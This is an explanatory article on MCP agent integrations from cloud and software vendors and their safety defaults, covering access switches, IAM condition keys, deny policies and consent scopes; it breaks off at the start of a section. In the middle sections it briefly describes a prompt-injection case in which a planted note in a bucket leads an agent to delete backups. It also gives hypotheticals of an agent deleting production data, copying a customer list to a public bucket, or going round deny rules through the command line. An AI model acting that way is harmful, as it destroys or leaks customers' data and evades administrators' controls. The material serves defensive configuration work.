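# Official agent integrations from cloud and software vendors, and the safety defaults they ship with

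## What an official agent integration is and what its defaults decide

An AI agent is a language model running inside a program that carries out the actions specified in the model's output, one after another, until a task is done. An official agent integration is software that a cloud or software company publishes so that agents can read and change what customers keep with it, such as files, databases, mail and whole servers. "Official" means only that the publisher is the company whose service the software connects to. Many other people have written integrations for the same services.

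Most of these integrations follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, released in November 2024. Before MCP, every new data source needed its own custom connection, according to Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*. With a shared standard, a vendor can write one server, a program that offers the vendor's service to agents, and any AI application that supports MCP can use it.

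The vendor also chooses the integration's initial settings. Some of these settings limit what an agent can do, and their initial values are safety defaults. These defaults and the user's existing permissions determine whether an agent can delete a company's files when it is first connected.

### The path of one request

Suppose a developer at a small company types "delete the storage buckets nobody uses" into Claude Code, Anthropic's coding program. The company keeps its files with Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. A bucket is a named container for files in S3, the AWS storage service. The developer has already connected Claude Code to the AWS MCP Server, AWS's official integration.

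Claude Code is the client here, the application that runs the agent and connects it to servers. Google Cloud, in the overview of its own servers, calls the application the "host" and reserves "client" for the component inside it that communicates with a server. In everyday use, "client" covers both.

The model only takes in and produces text, so it cannot access a bucket by itself. The client therefore first requests a list of tools from each connected server. A tool is a single operation, such as listing databases or sending a message. Under the Model Context Protocol specification, each tool has a name and a formal description of the inputs it accepts. The client gives the model this list along with the developer's sentence. When the model outputs a request for one of the tools, the client sends the server a tool call, which is a short piece of structured text. Hugging Face's *MCP Key Concepts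 and Architecture* gives an example with a tool name, `search_github`, and one argument, the words to search for.

AWS's *Understanding the MCP Server tools* lists nine tools. Five look up documentation, guidance and regional availability, and the other four work on the customer's account. The most important of those four is `call_aws`, a general command tool, which means a single tool that accepts any command in place of many narrow ones. It runs commands from the AWS API (application programming interface), the set of commands that AWS services accept from other programs. AWS (2025) put their number at more than 15,000 when it announced the server. Microsoft's *Azure MCP Server concepts* says that the server for Azure, Microsoft's cloud, shows the agent one tool per service by default, and that a customer can switch it to show more than 200 separate tools.

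A server can label its tools with annotations that indicate, for example, that a tool only reads data or that it may destroy data. Model Context Protocol (2026), a post from the project that maintains the standard, specifies that a client should assume an unlabeled tool changes things, may destroy them, is unsafe to repeat and reaches the outside world. The labels are hints that the protocol does not enforce. Each label also applies to a whole tool, so one label on `call_aws` has to cover both listing buckets, which is harmless, and deleting them.

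The hard part of the request is identifying buckets that "nobody uses", because S3 keeps no list of them. The model has to infer disuse from signs such as old dates or logs with little activity, and an archive of tax records can show much the same signs as an abandoned bucket. The agent can gather these signs one call at a time or use `run_script`, a tool that runs a short Python program on AWS's side with the user's permissions. The program runs in a sandbox, an enclosed environment with no access to the files on the developer's machine (AWS, 2026).

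When the model's output includes a call to delete something, the client may show a confirmation prompt so that a person can approve the action before it runs. In the demonstration that AWS published at the server's general release, Claude Code asked permission even to search the documentation. The MCP specification recommends such prompts but does not require them. A human "should" always be able to refuse a tool call, but the client's maker decides how the client asks. The server can also put a question to the user through a mechanism called elicitation, if the client supports it. Since the protocol version of 28 July 2026, the server does this by replying that it needs more input, and the client then gets the answer from the user and sends the call again, as Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* describes.

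The call includes a credential, which proves who is making it. AWS offers two ways to supply one. In the first, a small proxy program on the developer's machine signs the call with the AWS credentials already stored there. In the second, the developer signs in through a browser and approves the agent, and AWS issues a token that lasts up to an hour and that the client can renew. Many services tie such tokens to scopes, which are specific kinds of access that a user grants when connecting an application, such as reading mail but not sending it. AWS correctly states in its sign-in guide that approving an agent gives it no additional AWS permissions, but approval doesn't remove any either. Unless someone has written a narrower rule, the agent can do whatever the developer can do, including administrative actions if the developer has administrator rights.

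The server now translates the tool call into an ordinary AWS API call, adds two marks showing that it came through MCP, and forwards it to S3. According to a post on AWS's security blog, the MCP server verifies the caller's identity, and the destination service, in this case S3, checks whether the caller has permission for the action. That check uses IAM (identity and access management), the cloud platform's system of rules on which identity may do what to which resource. If the rules allow the developer to delete buckets and none of them mentions agents, S3 deletes the bucket.

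An administrator can use the marks to write a deny policy, an IAM rule that forbids an action even where another rule allows it. One example in the AWS post, which fits the request exactly, allows reading files and listing buckets but denies deleting either when the call comes through an AWS-managed MCP server. The developer could still delete the bucket by hand. So could an agent that bypassed the server and ran AWS's command-line program with the developer's stored credentials, because that call would carry no mark.

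The result returns along the same path as the call. CloudTrail, the AWS audit log, keeps a record, and the client passes the result to the model as more text. The client does the same with refusals, since the specification recommends passing tool errors to the model so that it can correct itself and try again.

The model receives everything it reads as text, just as it received the developer's instruction. This makes prompt injection possible, in which an outsider plants text in data an agent reads and the agent follows it as an instruction. If the company's website lets visitors upload files into one of the buckets, a visitor could upload a note saying that every bucket with "backup" in its name is obsolete and safe to remove. According to the Model Context Protocol post on annotations, models cannot reliably tell a user's instructions from ones an attacker has planted, and the danger depends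 on everything connected in a session. AWS doesn't control which other servers the developer has connected, and one of them may be able to send mail.

### Local and hosted, official and community

The AWS MCP Server is a hosted server, which means the vendor runs it and clients reach it over the network. A local server runs on the user's own machine with the user's credentials, and the client starts it with a line or two of configuration. AWS and Microsoft both released local servers before hosted ones. *Introducing AWS MCP Servers for code assistants (Part 1)* (Kim, Lewis and colleagues, 2025) presented the first AWS set as a way to bring AWS's best practices into coding assistants. The set covered tasks such as cost analysis and image generation.

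The page where AWS publishes its open-source servers recommends local servers for development, offline work and keeping credentials on one's own machine. AWS re:Post, the company's community site, gives reasons for adding hosted servers that have more to do with large customers, including enterprise security requirements, central control over patches, and outside agents that need to connect without an installation on every developer's computer. Google's *50+ fully managed MCP servers now available for Google Cloud services*, by Nagarajan and Gong, presents hosted servers as a way to avoid dealing with local ones at all.

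A local server keeps private data on the user's system only if the language model also runs there. Microsoft (2025), introducing a local server for Azure DevOps, its service for managing software projects, wrote that the server can reach private data without the data ever leaving the user's system. In the same post, Microsoft wrote that the server's purpose is to put project data into the language model's prompts, so a model hosted elsewhere receives that data.

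In a third arrangement, the customer runs a remote server inside its own infrastructure, and clients reach it over a network as they would a hosted one. Version 2.0 of the Azure server supports this, according to C# Corner's *Microsoft Announces Azure MCP Server 2.0 Stable Release for Enterprise AI Automation*.

A vendor can change a hosted server for everyone at once. Google's *Simplifying agent access while keeping organizations in control* (2026) counts this as a benefit, since agents that look up the tool list as they run pick up improvements automatically. They would also pick up a new, riskier tool this way. Local servers can change in much the same way, because the setup lines that AWS and Microsoft published for theirs fetch the latest version.

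An official server and a community one can look alike to users. TypingMind's *Google Workspace MCP* page lists a community server, written by an independent developer, that handles Gmail, Calendar, Drive and most of Google's other office apps and has about 3,200 stars (user bookmarks) on GitHub. But an outside developer doesn't control the service the server connects to. AWS can mark the calls that pass through its own server and let IAM rules refer to the mark, while the author of a community server has no say over those rules.

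Google opened its Workspace servers for mail, files, calendars, chat and contacts to developers in May 2026, in a post titled *New* (2026). The standard has also spread well beyond the large cloud vendors. Sentry, which sells error-tracking software, has a server that the Model Context Protocol documentation uses as its teaching example. Figma, which makes design software, also has a server. Its head of engineering says in Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* that more customers are using it to bring generated designs into Figma.

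| Vendor | Date | Kind of server |
|---|---|---|
| AWS | 1 April 2025 | Local, open source |
| Microsoft Azure DevOps | 13 October 2025 | Local, generally available |
| Microsoft's *Announcing Azure MCP Server 1.0.0 Stable Release* (2025) | 28 October 2025 | Local, open source |
| AWS | 30 November 2025 | Hosted, preview |
| GitHub | Before 16 March 2026 | Local and hosted |
| Cloudflare | Before 16 March 2026 | Hosted |
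| Google Cloud | Before 1 May 2026 | Hosted, over 50 servers, some in preview |
| Google Workspace | 1 May 2026 | Hosted, developer preview |
| AWS | 6 May 2026 | Hosted, generally available |
| Figma | By July 2026 | Hosted |
| Google Workspace | 24 November 2026 | Hosted, generally available |

### The decisions a vendor cannot avoid

Many customers leave a vendor's default settings in place. According to the Model Context Protocol post, only about 17% of users turn on GitHub's read-only mode, in which a server offers or carries out only operations that change nothing. Some of the rest will have wanted an agent that can write, but the vendor chose for those who never looked at the setting.

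The vendor of any server makes seven such choices, even if it doesn't consider them all. The first is who turns on access. Nagarajan and Gong write that every Google Cloud service is now "MCP-enabled by default". AWS used to require a separate permission to use its server but has dropped that requirement, so an administrator who wants no agents in the account has to write a rule to block them.

The defaults also determine whose authority the agent uses. The AWS server works with the developer's permissions, and so do Google's Workspace servers, according to their setup guide. Google Cloud also lets a customer create a separate identity for the agent, which could have fewer permissions than the person instructing it.

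An integration's choice of tools can rule out a request before permissions are checked. Google's Gmail server can search mail, read threads, write drafts and apply labels, but its tool list shows no generally available tool for sending a message (Smith, 2026, *Google Will Make AI Agents Use Its Workspace MCP Servers*). A storage server built the same way would have no tool for deleting buckets, so the developer's request would fail even if IAM allowed it.

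If the tool exists, the vendor has to decide which calls need a person's confirmation. In version 1.0 of the Azure server, Microsoft began requiring confirmation for tools that handle sensitive data. This is a different test from whether a tool can destroy something. Deleting a bucket of old log files, for example, is destructive but might not involve sensitive data.

A vendor can filter what its server returns to the agent for hostile text, or leave that to the client and the customer. Google Cloud's filter, Model Armor, scans tool calls and responses for injected instructions and leaks of sensitive data if the customer has enabled it.

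Documentation and logs matter because most people set up a server by copying the vendor's example. In its user guide, AWS advises customers to limit the agent's role to the minimum its task needs, but the setup in its launch demonstration uses the credentials on the author's laptop. If the agent deletes the wrong bucket, the company will find the call that did it in the log, and the marks on the call distinguish the agent's actions from the developer's.

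The last choice is terms and price. AWS charges nothing extra for its server, but customers pay for the cloud resources their agents use. Smith reports that from 1 February 2027, Google will require any tool that an AI agent drives to reach Workspace through Google's own MCP servers. For developers without the partner access that the sending tools require, Google's tool list would then largely determine what an agent may do with Gmail.

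## Who switches agent access on

Some vendors keep agent access off until an administrator enables it, and others open it to everyone who already has an account. If a vendor publishes a local server, any user can install it without asking anyone. In late 2025, AWS and Google Cloud both required an extra step to use their hosted servers, but both had removed it by May 2026.

Requiring an administrator to turn on agent access mainly helps with timing, because the administrator knows that agents are coming and can narrow people's permissions first. If a company never looks at the setting, access stays off. The drawback is delay. Developers who have to wait can let a coding agent use the vendor's command-line program instead, which leaves the administrator with less to see than a hosted server would. A switch can also open every operation at once, with no way to allow only some of them.

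The argument for opening access to every account holder is that the agent works with the user's permissions, so it can do nothing that the user couldn't do by hand. Administrators also avoid having to keep a second set of permissions for agents consistent with the first. These are good reasons, but administrators wrote the existing permissions with people in mind. The developer in the running example may have permission to delete buckets because someone needs to do it in an emergency twice a year, and the company trusts the developer not to use it otherwise. An agent with the same permission can delete forty buckets in one script after misjudging which ones are in use.

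Local installation suits a developer who wants to try something quickly. AWS's open-source servers run locally, so an administrator has no hosted endpoint to turn off. In a security bulletin about its local API server, AWS (2026) called IAM the primary access control, so what the agent can do depends largely on the credentials on the laptop. An administrator can sometimes control the client instead. Classmethod's *I tried using the organization setting added to Amazon Q Developer* covers an organization-wide setting for disabling MCP in Amazon Q Developer, AWS's coding assistant. The setting doesn't affect developers who use a different client.

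### AWS retires its own permissions

When AWS released its hosted server as a preview on 30 November 2025, using it took permissions that existed only for that purpose. IAM gives a new user or role no permissions at all, so most people started without access. In its setup guide for the preview, AWS told administrators to skip the permissions step and everybody else to add a policy allowing three actions:

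- `aws-mcp:InvokeMcp`, for using the service at all
- `aws-mcp:CallReadOnlyTool`, for tools that only read
- `aws-mcp:CallReadWriteTool`, for tools that can also make changes, including `call_aws`

A customer could block agents by not granting these permissions. To also stop administrators and anyone else whose policies allowed everything, it could write a deny policy that named the actions. It could also grant the first two permissions and withhold `CallReadWriteTool`, which let agents use the read-only tools but not `call_aws`. The ready-made policy in the setup guide allowed all three, so customers who copied it also allowed `call_aws`, probably without noticing that they could withhold it.

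On 2 March 2026, AWS announced on its security blog that it would end this arrangement. It gave no date beyond "starting soon". AWS said customers wanted a simpler model in which agents work with the permissions they had already written. It added that its MCP servers would then work from a user's ordinary permissions, as its command-line program and programming libraries already do.

As a result, only the destination service checks permissions, as it did for the bucket request. Customers could leave the three old actions in their policies, but AWS no longer checked them, so a rule denying `aws-mcp:InvokeMcp` to a company's whole staff no longer blocked anything.

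The exact date of this change is unclear. AWS presented it as part of general availability on 6 May 2026, but *Enforcing AI Governance Across AWS Organizations*, an article by the cloud security firm Sonrai Security that was online by 1 April, describes the old permissions as already superseded. Some deny policies had therefore probably stopped working at least five weeks before the launch.

Neither the March post nor the AWS launch announcement of 6 May warns customers that existing deny policies will stop working. The March post explains that the separate permissions will become unnecessary, and it includes a new rule for blocking agents across an organization. The warning is in the user guide, where AWS (2026) writes that the old actions "have no effect" and that customers who used them to block access must rewrite their policies. The guide's document history omits the change from its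 30 April entry for general availability. AWS also covers the problem on its troubleshooting page, under the heading "My Deny policy using aws-mcp actions no longer blocks access", but an administrator would normally look there only after finding that the block had failed. AWS may have written to affected customers directly, though none of these documents mentions it.

Customers who had never written a deny policy may have outnumbered those who had. During the preview, their ordinary staff couldn't use the server because nobody had granted them access. After the change, those staff could use it with whatever AWS permissions they held, without anyone at the company doing anything. The guide's instruction to rewrite deny policies didn't help these customers, since they had none to rewrite.

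The replacement rule denies every action on every resource when a request is marked `aws:ViaAWSMCPService`. An administrator can attach it as a service control policy, which limits what the accounts in an organization can do regardless of what their own policies allow. Sonrai Security attached the rule to an account and used `call_aws` to request a list of buckets. The request failed with an error that named the service control policy. The rule takes effect later than the old permissions did, when a call reaches a service such as S3. The agent can still connect to the server and search the documentation, which has required no AWS credentials since general availability.

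The rule doesn't cover an agent that runs AWS commands locally, so Sonrai Security suggests treating any user action as possibly AI-assisted and concentrating on which privileges each identity needs. This partly supports AWS's decision, because a permission for one server never stopped an agent that had a terminal. That permission did stop agents that had no other way in, and it gave a company time to think before the first connection. The new rule can still stop those agents, but it gives a company time to think only if the company knows to write the rule in advance.

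On 9 July 2026, AWS introduced browser sign-in for connecting agents, which requires the user to have two permissions, `signin:AuthorizeOAuth2Access` and `signin:CreateOAuth2Token`. Users without them start with access off on this route, and an administrator can grant both by attaching a ready-made policy. AWS also lets only approved agents register themselves, and its list of approved addresses includes those for Claude, ChatGPT, Cursor and Visual Studio Code. But AWS has kept the older route through the local proxy, which needs only the developer's stored credentials, so withholding the sign-in permissions would not stop Claude Code on a laptop from connecting that way.

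The change may not cover every AWS server either. In March, AWS advised customers to check the documentation for each one. AWS's *Actions, resources, and condition keys for Amazon EKS MCP Server* still lists separate permissions for the server that manages Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines. The listing doesn't prove that the server enforces these permissions, so an administrator who relies on one should test it.

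### Google Cloud turns its servers on

Google Cloud released its MCP servers in preview on 10 December 2025, starting with Maps, BigQuery (its data analysis service), Compute Engine and Kubernetes Engine, according to heise online's *Google integrates Model Context Protocol into cloud services*. At that stage, someone had to enable a product's MCP server in each project (the container in which Google Cloud groups a customer's resources), in addition to enabling the product itself. Google Cloud's *gcloud beta services mcp* lists the commands. An organization could also control MCP use across its projects with the policy setting `gcp.managed.allowedMCPServices`.

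On 17 February 2026, Google announced in its Cloud release notes that after 17 March its MCP servers would be turned on automatically with any supported service. It said that organization policies based on the old setting would then stop working, and that customers who weren't already using the setting could no longer start. The change began on 17 March and spread gradually across regions. Default-on access therefore began about six weeks before the general availability date of 1 May. It also covers slightly less than the "every Google Cloud service" described by Nagarajan and Gong, since the release notes refer to supported products.

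Google gave customers better notice than AWS did. It told them four weeks ahead, gave an exact date and said plainly that their existing policies would stop working. But the notice reached only people who read release notes for MCP servers, and a company with no interest in agents has little reason to read those.

At the project level, the only switch for agent access is currently the one for the product itself. According to Google Cloud's *Enable supported products*, anyone with the Service Usage Admin role can turn on a product's API, which also turns on its agent endpoint. Someone who enables BigQuery to produce a sales report therefore also enables its MCP server, possibly without knowing it. The same guide puts the security settings for agents under the heading "Optional". eCommerceNews Australia reports that activating the API for Google's Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform also turns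 on the platform's new server, which lets outside agents call AI models and manage notebooks.

An open endpoint does not by itself give anyone access, however. Google Cloud's *Control MCP use with Identity and Access Management* says that a caller needs the `mcp.tools.call` permission as well as the ordinary permission for the data or resource. Its *Access control with Identity and Access Management* tells administrators to grant `mcp.tools.call` through the MCP Tool User role. Google removed its project-level switch but kept a user-level permission, whereas AWS dropped its user-level permission.

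How much this protects a customer depends on who already holds the permission. Google Cloud's list of roles made for MCP includes two that let a person call tools, MCP Admin and MCP Tool User. The list doesn't show whether the permission also comes with Owner, Editor or Viewer, the broad roles that small companies often give their developers. If Editor includes it, a large share of developers could connect an agent on 17 March without asking. If none of the broad roles does, an administrator would have to grant developers the permission first, despite the phrase "MCP-enabled by default". An administrator can check which permissions Editor includes by running `gcloud iam roles describe roles/editor`. Google also supplies a sample deny policy that blocks `mcp.tools.call` for all users, whatever their role.

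### Switches at software vendors

Software companies usually give administrators a page for managing connected applications, but the default settings differ. In late 2025, GitHub had a policy named "MCP servers in Copilot" for organizations that paid for Copilot, its coding assistant, and it was off until an owner enabled it. The policy applied only to Copilot. If a developer connected Claude Code to GitHub's MCP server with a personal access token, the organization's rules for tokens and outside applications applied instead.

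Atlassian, which makes the project tracker Jira and the documentation tool Confluence, had the opposite default at that time. The first employee to approve the connection on a consent screen also installed the integration for the company's whole site. Administrators could block users from installing apps beforehand, or find the integration in their list of connected apps afterward and remove it. Both vendors may have changed these defaults since, so administrators should check the current setting.

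Google made the preview of its Workspace server available to every Workspace customer from the start, with separate rules for agents that use it heavily.

GitHub's policy was the stricter default, but it was also easier to avoid by accident because whether it applied depended on the developer's client. A control on the service's side covers every client that connects through the official server. For a company that wants to know about agents before they connect, the best option would be a service-side control that keeps agent access off by default. Google Cloud had this during its preview, and AWS had it for everyone except administrators.

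### The developer's first day

Suppose the developer from the running example has permission to delete storage buckets but is not an administrator. The developer wants to connect an agent on the day each arrangement takes effect.

| Arrangement | Could the developer connect an agent that acts? | Where an administrator could see it |
|---|---|---|
| AWS preview, 30 November 2025 | Only after someone granted the three permissions | In the developer's IAM policies, before first use |
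| AWS at general availability, 6 May 2026 | Yes, with existing credentials | In usage counts and logs, after first use |
| AWS browser sign-in, 9 July 2026 | Only with the two sign-in permissions | In IAM policies, then in a log entry for the approval |
| Google Cloud preview, 10 December 2025 | Only where someone had enabled the service's MCP server | In the project's list of enabled MCP servers |
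| Google Cloud from 17 March 2026 | Yes, with `mcp.tools.call` and access to the resource | In role assignments and audit logs |
| GitHub through Copilot, late 2025 | Only after an owner enabled the policy | On the organization's policy page |
| Atlassian, late 2025 | Yes, by approving a consent screen (for Jira or Confluence data) | In the list of connected apps, afterward |
| Local AWS server | Yes, with existing credentials | On the developer's machine |

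At AWS, the quickest check is in CloudWatch, the company's monitoring service. AWS automatically publishes a count of calls to each of the server's tools there, free of charge, under the name AWS-MCP. If the count for `call_aws` is above zero, somebody has connected an agent and it has tried to run AWS commands. An administrator who expects no agents can set an alarm on that count. The count isn't broken down by person, so the name has to come from CloudTrail, AWS's activity log. AWS's sample log entry for a tool call is a "data" event, which CloudTrail records only if the customer turns on data-event logging. CloudTrail records the deletion of a bucket by default because it is a different kind of event.

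With browser sign-in, CloudTrail records the approval itself, including the user and the client, so an administrator can learn of the connection before the agent has done anything.

At Google Cloud, an administrator can start with the people who hold the MCP Tool User role, then check the audit logs for actual calls. Google's Agent Registry is a directory where customers can find and manage agents, MCP servers and tools. The vendor's admin pages would not list a local server, and the server's calls carry no identifying mark, so the company would have to inspect the laptop or ask the developer.

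## Whose authority the agent uses and how it is narrowed

A vendor can give an agent all of the user's permissions, let the user grant only some of them when connecting, or have the customer create a separate identity for the agent. AWS and Google Cloud start with the user's full permissions and leave the customer to narrow them. Cloudflare and several software vendors let the user grant fewer permissions when connecting, although the user often has to ask for this.

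### The case for each arrangement

Cloud vendors favor using the person's own permissions first because it leaves a single set of rules to maintain. An administrator who removes someone's access to payroll data removes the agent's access at the same moment. The service also checks permissions outside the model, so text hidden in a file can't change how S3 evaluates a request, even if it changes which requests the model sends. AWS makes a version of this argument in a security blog post on access patterns for agents, where it recommends fixed IAM rules because nobody can predict which tools an agent will call.

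This is a good argument for setting limits in IAM, but a weaker one for leaving existing permissions unchanged, since administrators wrote them for people. In the same post, AWS tells customers to assume that an agent could use any permission it has. In one of its examples, which is close to the running example, an agent studying storage costs wrongly concludes that frequently used production data is unused and deletes it. IAM would be working correctly when it allowed the deletion, because the developer had permission to delete that data.

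According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, Google argues that someone can manipulate an agent without breaking any identity rule, so customers also need network controls on where data can go. For example, a developer might reasonably have permission to read the customer list and to write to a public bucket. An agent with those permissions could copy the list into the bucket without violating either one. The case for existing IAM as the right boundary is therefore stronger than the case that it is sufficient.

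Letting users grant an agent only some of their permissions when they connect it suits people who have no administrator to help them. Users know the task, so someone who wants an agent to find invoices in a mailbox can withhold permission to send mail. But they have to choose before the agent starts, when nobody knows what it will need. Application makers also have an incentive to ask for every permission. Umesh Malik, a software engineer quoted in InfoQ (2026), says that asking for few permissions breaks advanced uses, while asking for all of them drives users away from the consent screen.

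A separate identity makes most sense for an agent that runs unattended or does the same job every day. A company can work out what permissions a nightly cleanup needs, grant only those, and later shut the agent off without locking out an employee. Google Cloud recommends a separate identity for production work. It also notes that when a client connects with a person's own identity, the logs attribute the client's actions to that person. However, somebody has to create the separate identity, choose its permissions and review them, and a developer with one quick question about a storage bucket is unlikely to wait for that.

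### AWS marks the agent's calls

AWS marks an agent's calls with two condition keys, which are facts about a request that an IAM rule can test. The first, `aws:ViaAWSMCPService`, is true when a call came through any MCP server that AWS hosts. The second, `aws:CalledViaAWSMCP`, holds the server's name, such as `aws-mcp.amazonaws.com` for the main server or `eks-mcp.amazonaws.com` for the one that manages Kubernetes. AWS adds both keys inside its own service, so a caller can't forge them.

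The policy below would let the developer in the running example delete buckets by hand but prevent the agent from deleting them. It extends AWS's published sample, which doesn't give anyone permission to delete.

```json
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [
    {
      "Sid": "DeveloperMayReadAndDelete",
      "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": [
        "s3:ListAllMyBuckets",
        "s3:ListBucket",
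        "s3:GetObject",
        "s3:DeleteObject",
        "s3:DeleteBucket"
      ],
      "Resource": "*"
    },
    {
      "Sid": "AgentMayNotDelete",
      "Effect": "Deny",
      "Action": [
        "s3:DeleteObject",
        "s3:DeleteObjectVersion",
        "s3:DeleteBucket",
        "s3:PutLifecycleConfiguration"
      ],
      "Resource": "*",
      "Condition": {
        "Bool": { "aws:ViaAWSMCPService": "true" }
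      }
    }
  ]
}
```

The second statement lists four actions because there are several ways to lose a bucket's contents. S3 deletes only empty buckets, so an agent would have to delete the files first, including any older versions S3 has kept. An agent that could write a lifecycle rule wouldn't need to delete anything itself, because the rule can make S3 delete files automatically after a set number of days.

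Suppose the agent first asks for a list of buckets:

1. The model's output contains a request for `call_aws` with the command `aws s3api list-buckets`, and the client sends it with the developer's credentials.
2. The AWS server verifies the credentials, sets `aws:ViaAWSMCPService` to true, and forwards the request to S3.
3. IAM refuses everything that no rule allows, so the request needs a matching "Allow" and must not match any "Deny". Listing buckets is the action `s3:ListAllMyBuckets`, which the second statement doesn't mention.
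4. The first statement allows the action, and S3 returns the list.

The agent then decides that a bucket called `reports-2019` is unused and tries to delete it:

1. The client sends `aws s3api delete-bucket --bucket reports-2019` by the same route, and AWS adds the same marks.
2. The first statement allows `s3:DeleteBucket`. The second denies it, and its condition is met because the mark is true.
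3. A deny overrides an allow, so S3 refuses and the bucket stays.
4. The client passes an `AccessDenied` error to the model, which may report the problem or try something else.

If the developer checks the bucket, agrees that nobody needs it and runs the same command in a terminal, the second statement doesn't apply and S3 deletes the bucket. An `AccessDenied` error can also mean that the developer never had the permission, and AWS advises checking for both causes. Running the command by hand would show which cause applies but might delete the bucket, so reading the policy is safer.

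The rule blocks only the actions it lists. If another policy lets the developer write files, the agent can still overwrite them, which destroys the old contents unless the bucket keeps versions. A company could instead deny every marked S3 action except a few read actions. This rule would need only a short list of exceptions and would also block new actions that AWS adds later.

Conditions are easy to get slightly wrong, and AWS did so in its own examples. A March 2026 post on the AWS security blog included a rule meant to allow Kubernetes operations through the Kubernetes MCP server but not through other MCP servers. The rule denied those operations whenever `aws:CalledViaAWSMCP` was not equal to the Kubernetes server's name. In IAM, a "not equal" test also succeeds when the key is missing, as it is when a person works directly. The rule would therefore have blocked a company's own staff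 from Kubernetes operations unless they went through that server. The version in AWS's access-patterns post fixes this by denying the operations only when the call also came through an AWS-hosted MCP server.

AWS also gives conflicting descriptions of `aws:ViaAWSMCPService` on direct calls. According to its condition keys reference, the value is false, but according to its access-patterns post, the key is absent. The policy above works either way because it denies only when the value is true. A rule that allowed deletion only when the value is false could block people as well as agents if the key is absent on direct calls.

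A third key, `aws:IsMcpServiceAction`, looks similar but covers only permission to use an MCP server, not what that server then does in other services. A deny rule built on this key would therefore not protect a bucket. AWS's *Actions, resources, and condition keys for Amazon ECS MCP Service*, for example, lists two such permissions for a server that manages containers (packaged software): one for using the server and one for calling its read-only tools. The ready-made policy `AWSMcpServiceActionsFullAccess` has a misleading name, since AWS states that the policy grants no access to the actions a server goes on to take.

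AWS's documentation says the marks cover only calls made through its hosted MCP servers, so the underlying identity's permissions have to limit everything else.

### Google Cloud checks the tool call separately

Google Cloud requires a permission for tool calls, `mcp.tools.call`, in addition to the ordinary permission for the resource. For example, a caller needs both `mcp.tools.call` and `bigquery.datasets.get` to read the description of a BigQuery dataset. An administrator can attach conditions to `mcp.tools.call`, according to Google Cloud's guide to controlling MCP use.

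| Condition | What it tests | Allow policy | Deny policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| `resource.service` | The service, such as BigQuery | Yes | Yes |
| `tool.name` | A single tool, such as `list_instances` | Yes | Yes |
| `request.auth.oauth.client_id` | The registered client application | No | Yes |
| `tool.isReadOnly` | Whether the tool's label marks it as read-only | No | Yes |

These conditions can distinguish an agent from the person whose identity it uses, much as the AWS marks do. In one of Google's samples, the administrator gives a user the MCP Tool User role only for `list_instances`, a tool that lists virtual machines. If the user also has permission to delete machines, they can still do so in Google's web console, which doesn't require `mcp.tools.call`, but an agent calling a deletion tool with the same identity fails the first check.

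The role in Google Cloud's list covers every MCP server enabled in the project unless a condition limits it. Allow policies are additive, so if a developer has the role twice, once for a single tool and once without conditions, the restriction has no effect. An administrator can set a firm limit with a deny policy, which overrides both grants.

Google's conditions can test which client is calling. The two AWS marks identify only the server, so a rule that uses them alone can't allow Claude Code while refusing ChatGPT. Google's servers also don't let clients register themselves, so a customer using this sign-in method creates the client ID and can create a different one for each application. The ID identifies a registration rather than the application itself, so the rule is of little use unless the customer keeps the matching secret out of other applications.

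The AWS marks are better for limiting an agent to particular resources. An AWS customer could change `"Resource": "*"` in the policy above so that the agent may delete only test buckets. Google's MCP conditions work only with `mcp.tools.call`, so an administrator can't combine them with the permission to delete a bucket. A limit on particular buckets therefore has to go in Google's ordinary permissions, where it also restricts the person unless the agent has its own identity.

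Some Google servers fall outside these controls altogether:

- The conditions can't restrict the server for Resource Manager, the service that organizes a customer's projects and folders.
- IAM rules don't apply to Google's MCP servers outside Google Cloud. In its overview, Google Cloud tells customers to use their existing administrative controls for those. The Workspace servers for mail and files presumably belong to this group.

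The second exclusion is easy to miss because Google contradicts itself. Google says its sample policy for blocking all tool use covers "Google and Google Cloud MCP server tools", but says in the same guide that IAM can't control servers outside Google Cloud. Until Google corrects this, administrators should assume the sample policy doesn't protect mail or files, and should test it.

Administrators have to manage the service and tool conditions from the command line because the web console doesn't offer them. They also can't combine these conditions with tags, the labels many companies use to separate test resources from live ones.

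### Cloudflare asks for more access as the agent needs it

Cloudflare, whose network speeds up and protects websites, relies more on the choices a user makes when connecting an application. It uses OAuth, the standard behind the screens where a user signs in and approves an application's access. Cloudflare changed this process in three ways in 2026.

In April, Cloudflare (2026) began letting users limit an application to chosen accounts. For instance, a consultant with access to ten clients' accounts could connect an agent to only one. The user still had to accept every scope the application requested or refuse the connection.

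Cloudflare then introduced optional scopes, which InfoQ reported in September. Users can now decline scopes that the application's owner has marked as optional. Cloudflare's *From all-or-nothing to task-based OAuth consent* gives the example of an MCP server, which may request broad access because an agent could in theory use all of it, even though most users wouldn't want to grant that much.

Cloudflare's defaults still favor broad access. Every scope is required unless the owner changes it, according to Cloudflare's instructions for creating an OAuth client. The consent screen also starts with all requested permissions selected, according to a preview of Cloudflare's documentation. Choosing "Read only" removes only optional scopes, so a required scope that allows changes remains.

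The third change addresses the timing problem. On 19 October 2026, Cloudflare (2026) added step-up authorization to its main MCP server, the one for its API. A user can choose "Minimal" on the consent page and approve more access later, when a particular call needs it. Suppose someone starts this way and then asks the agent to change a DNS record, the entry that directs a web address to the right computer:

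1. The client sends the tool call with the token it already has.
2. The server finds that the token lacks the necessary scope and returns an `insufficient_scope` error that names it.
3. The client asks the user to approve that scope.
4. If the user agrees, the client gets a token with the extra scope and can send the call again. If the user refuses, the record stays as it was.

The user now decides with a specific task in view, and so is better informed than when deciding at the start. This also reduces the incentive to request every scope upfront, because a missing scope prompts a request to the user instead of breaking a feature. AWS's browser sign-in has no comparable step. In the process AWS documents, users approve the agent but do not choose which of their permissions to give it.

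Step-up authorization works only in clients that support it, and the user has to choose "Minimal" to start with the least access. Cloudflare keeps the scopes a user has already granted, so an agent allowed to change DNS for one task on Monday may still be able to change it on Friday. After a few weeks of varied work, the agent could have nearly full access. The user has to remember to revoke the application's access from the Cloudflare dashboard.

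### Limits in the credential at Stripe, Supabase and GitHub

Many software vendors don't offer thousands of separate permissions, as IAM does, but their customers can often narrow an agent's access by giving it a credential with fewer permissions. The details below describe these products in late 2025 and may have changed since.

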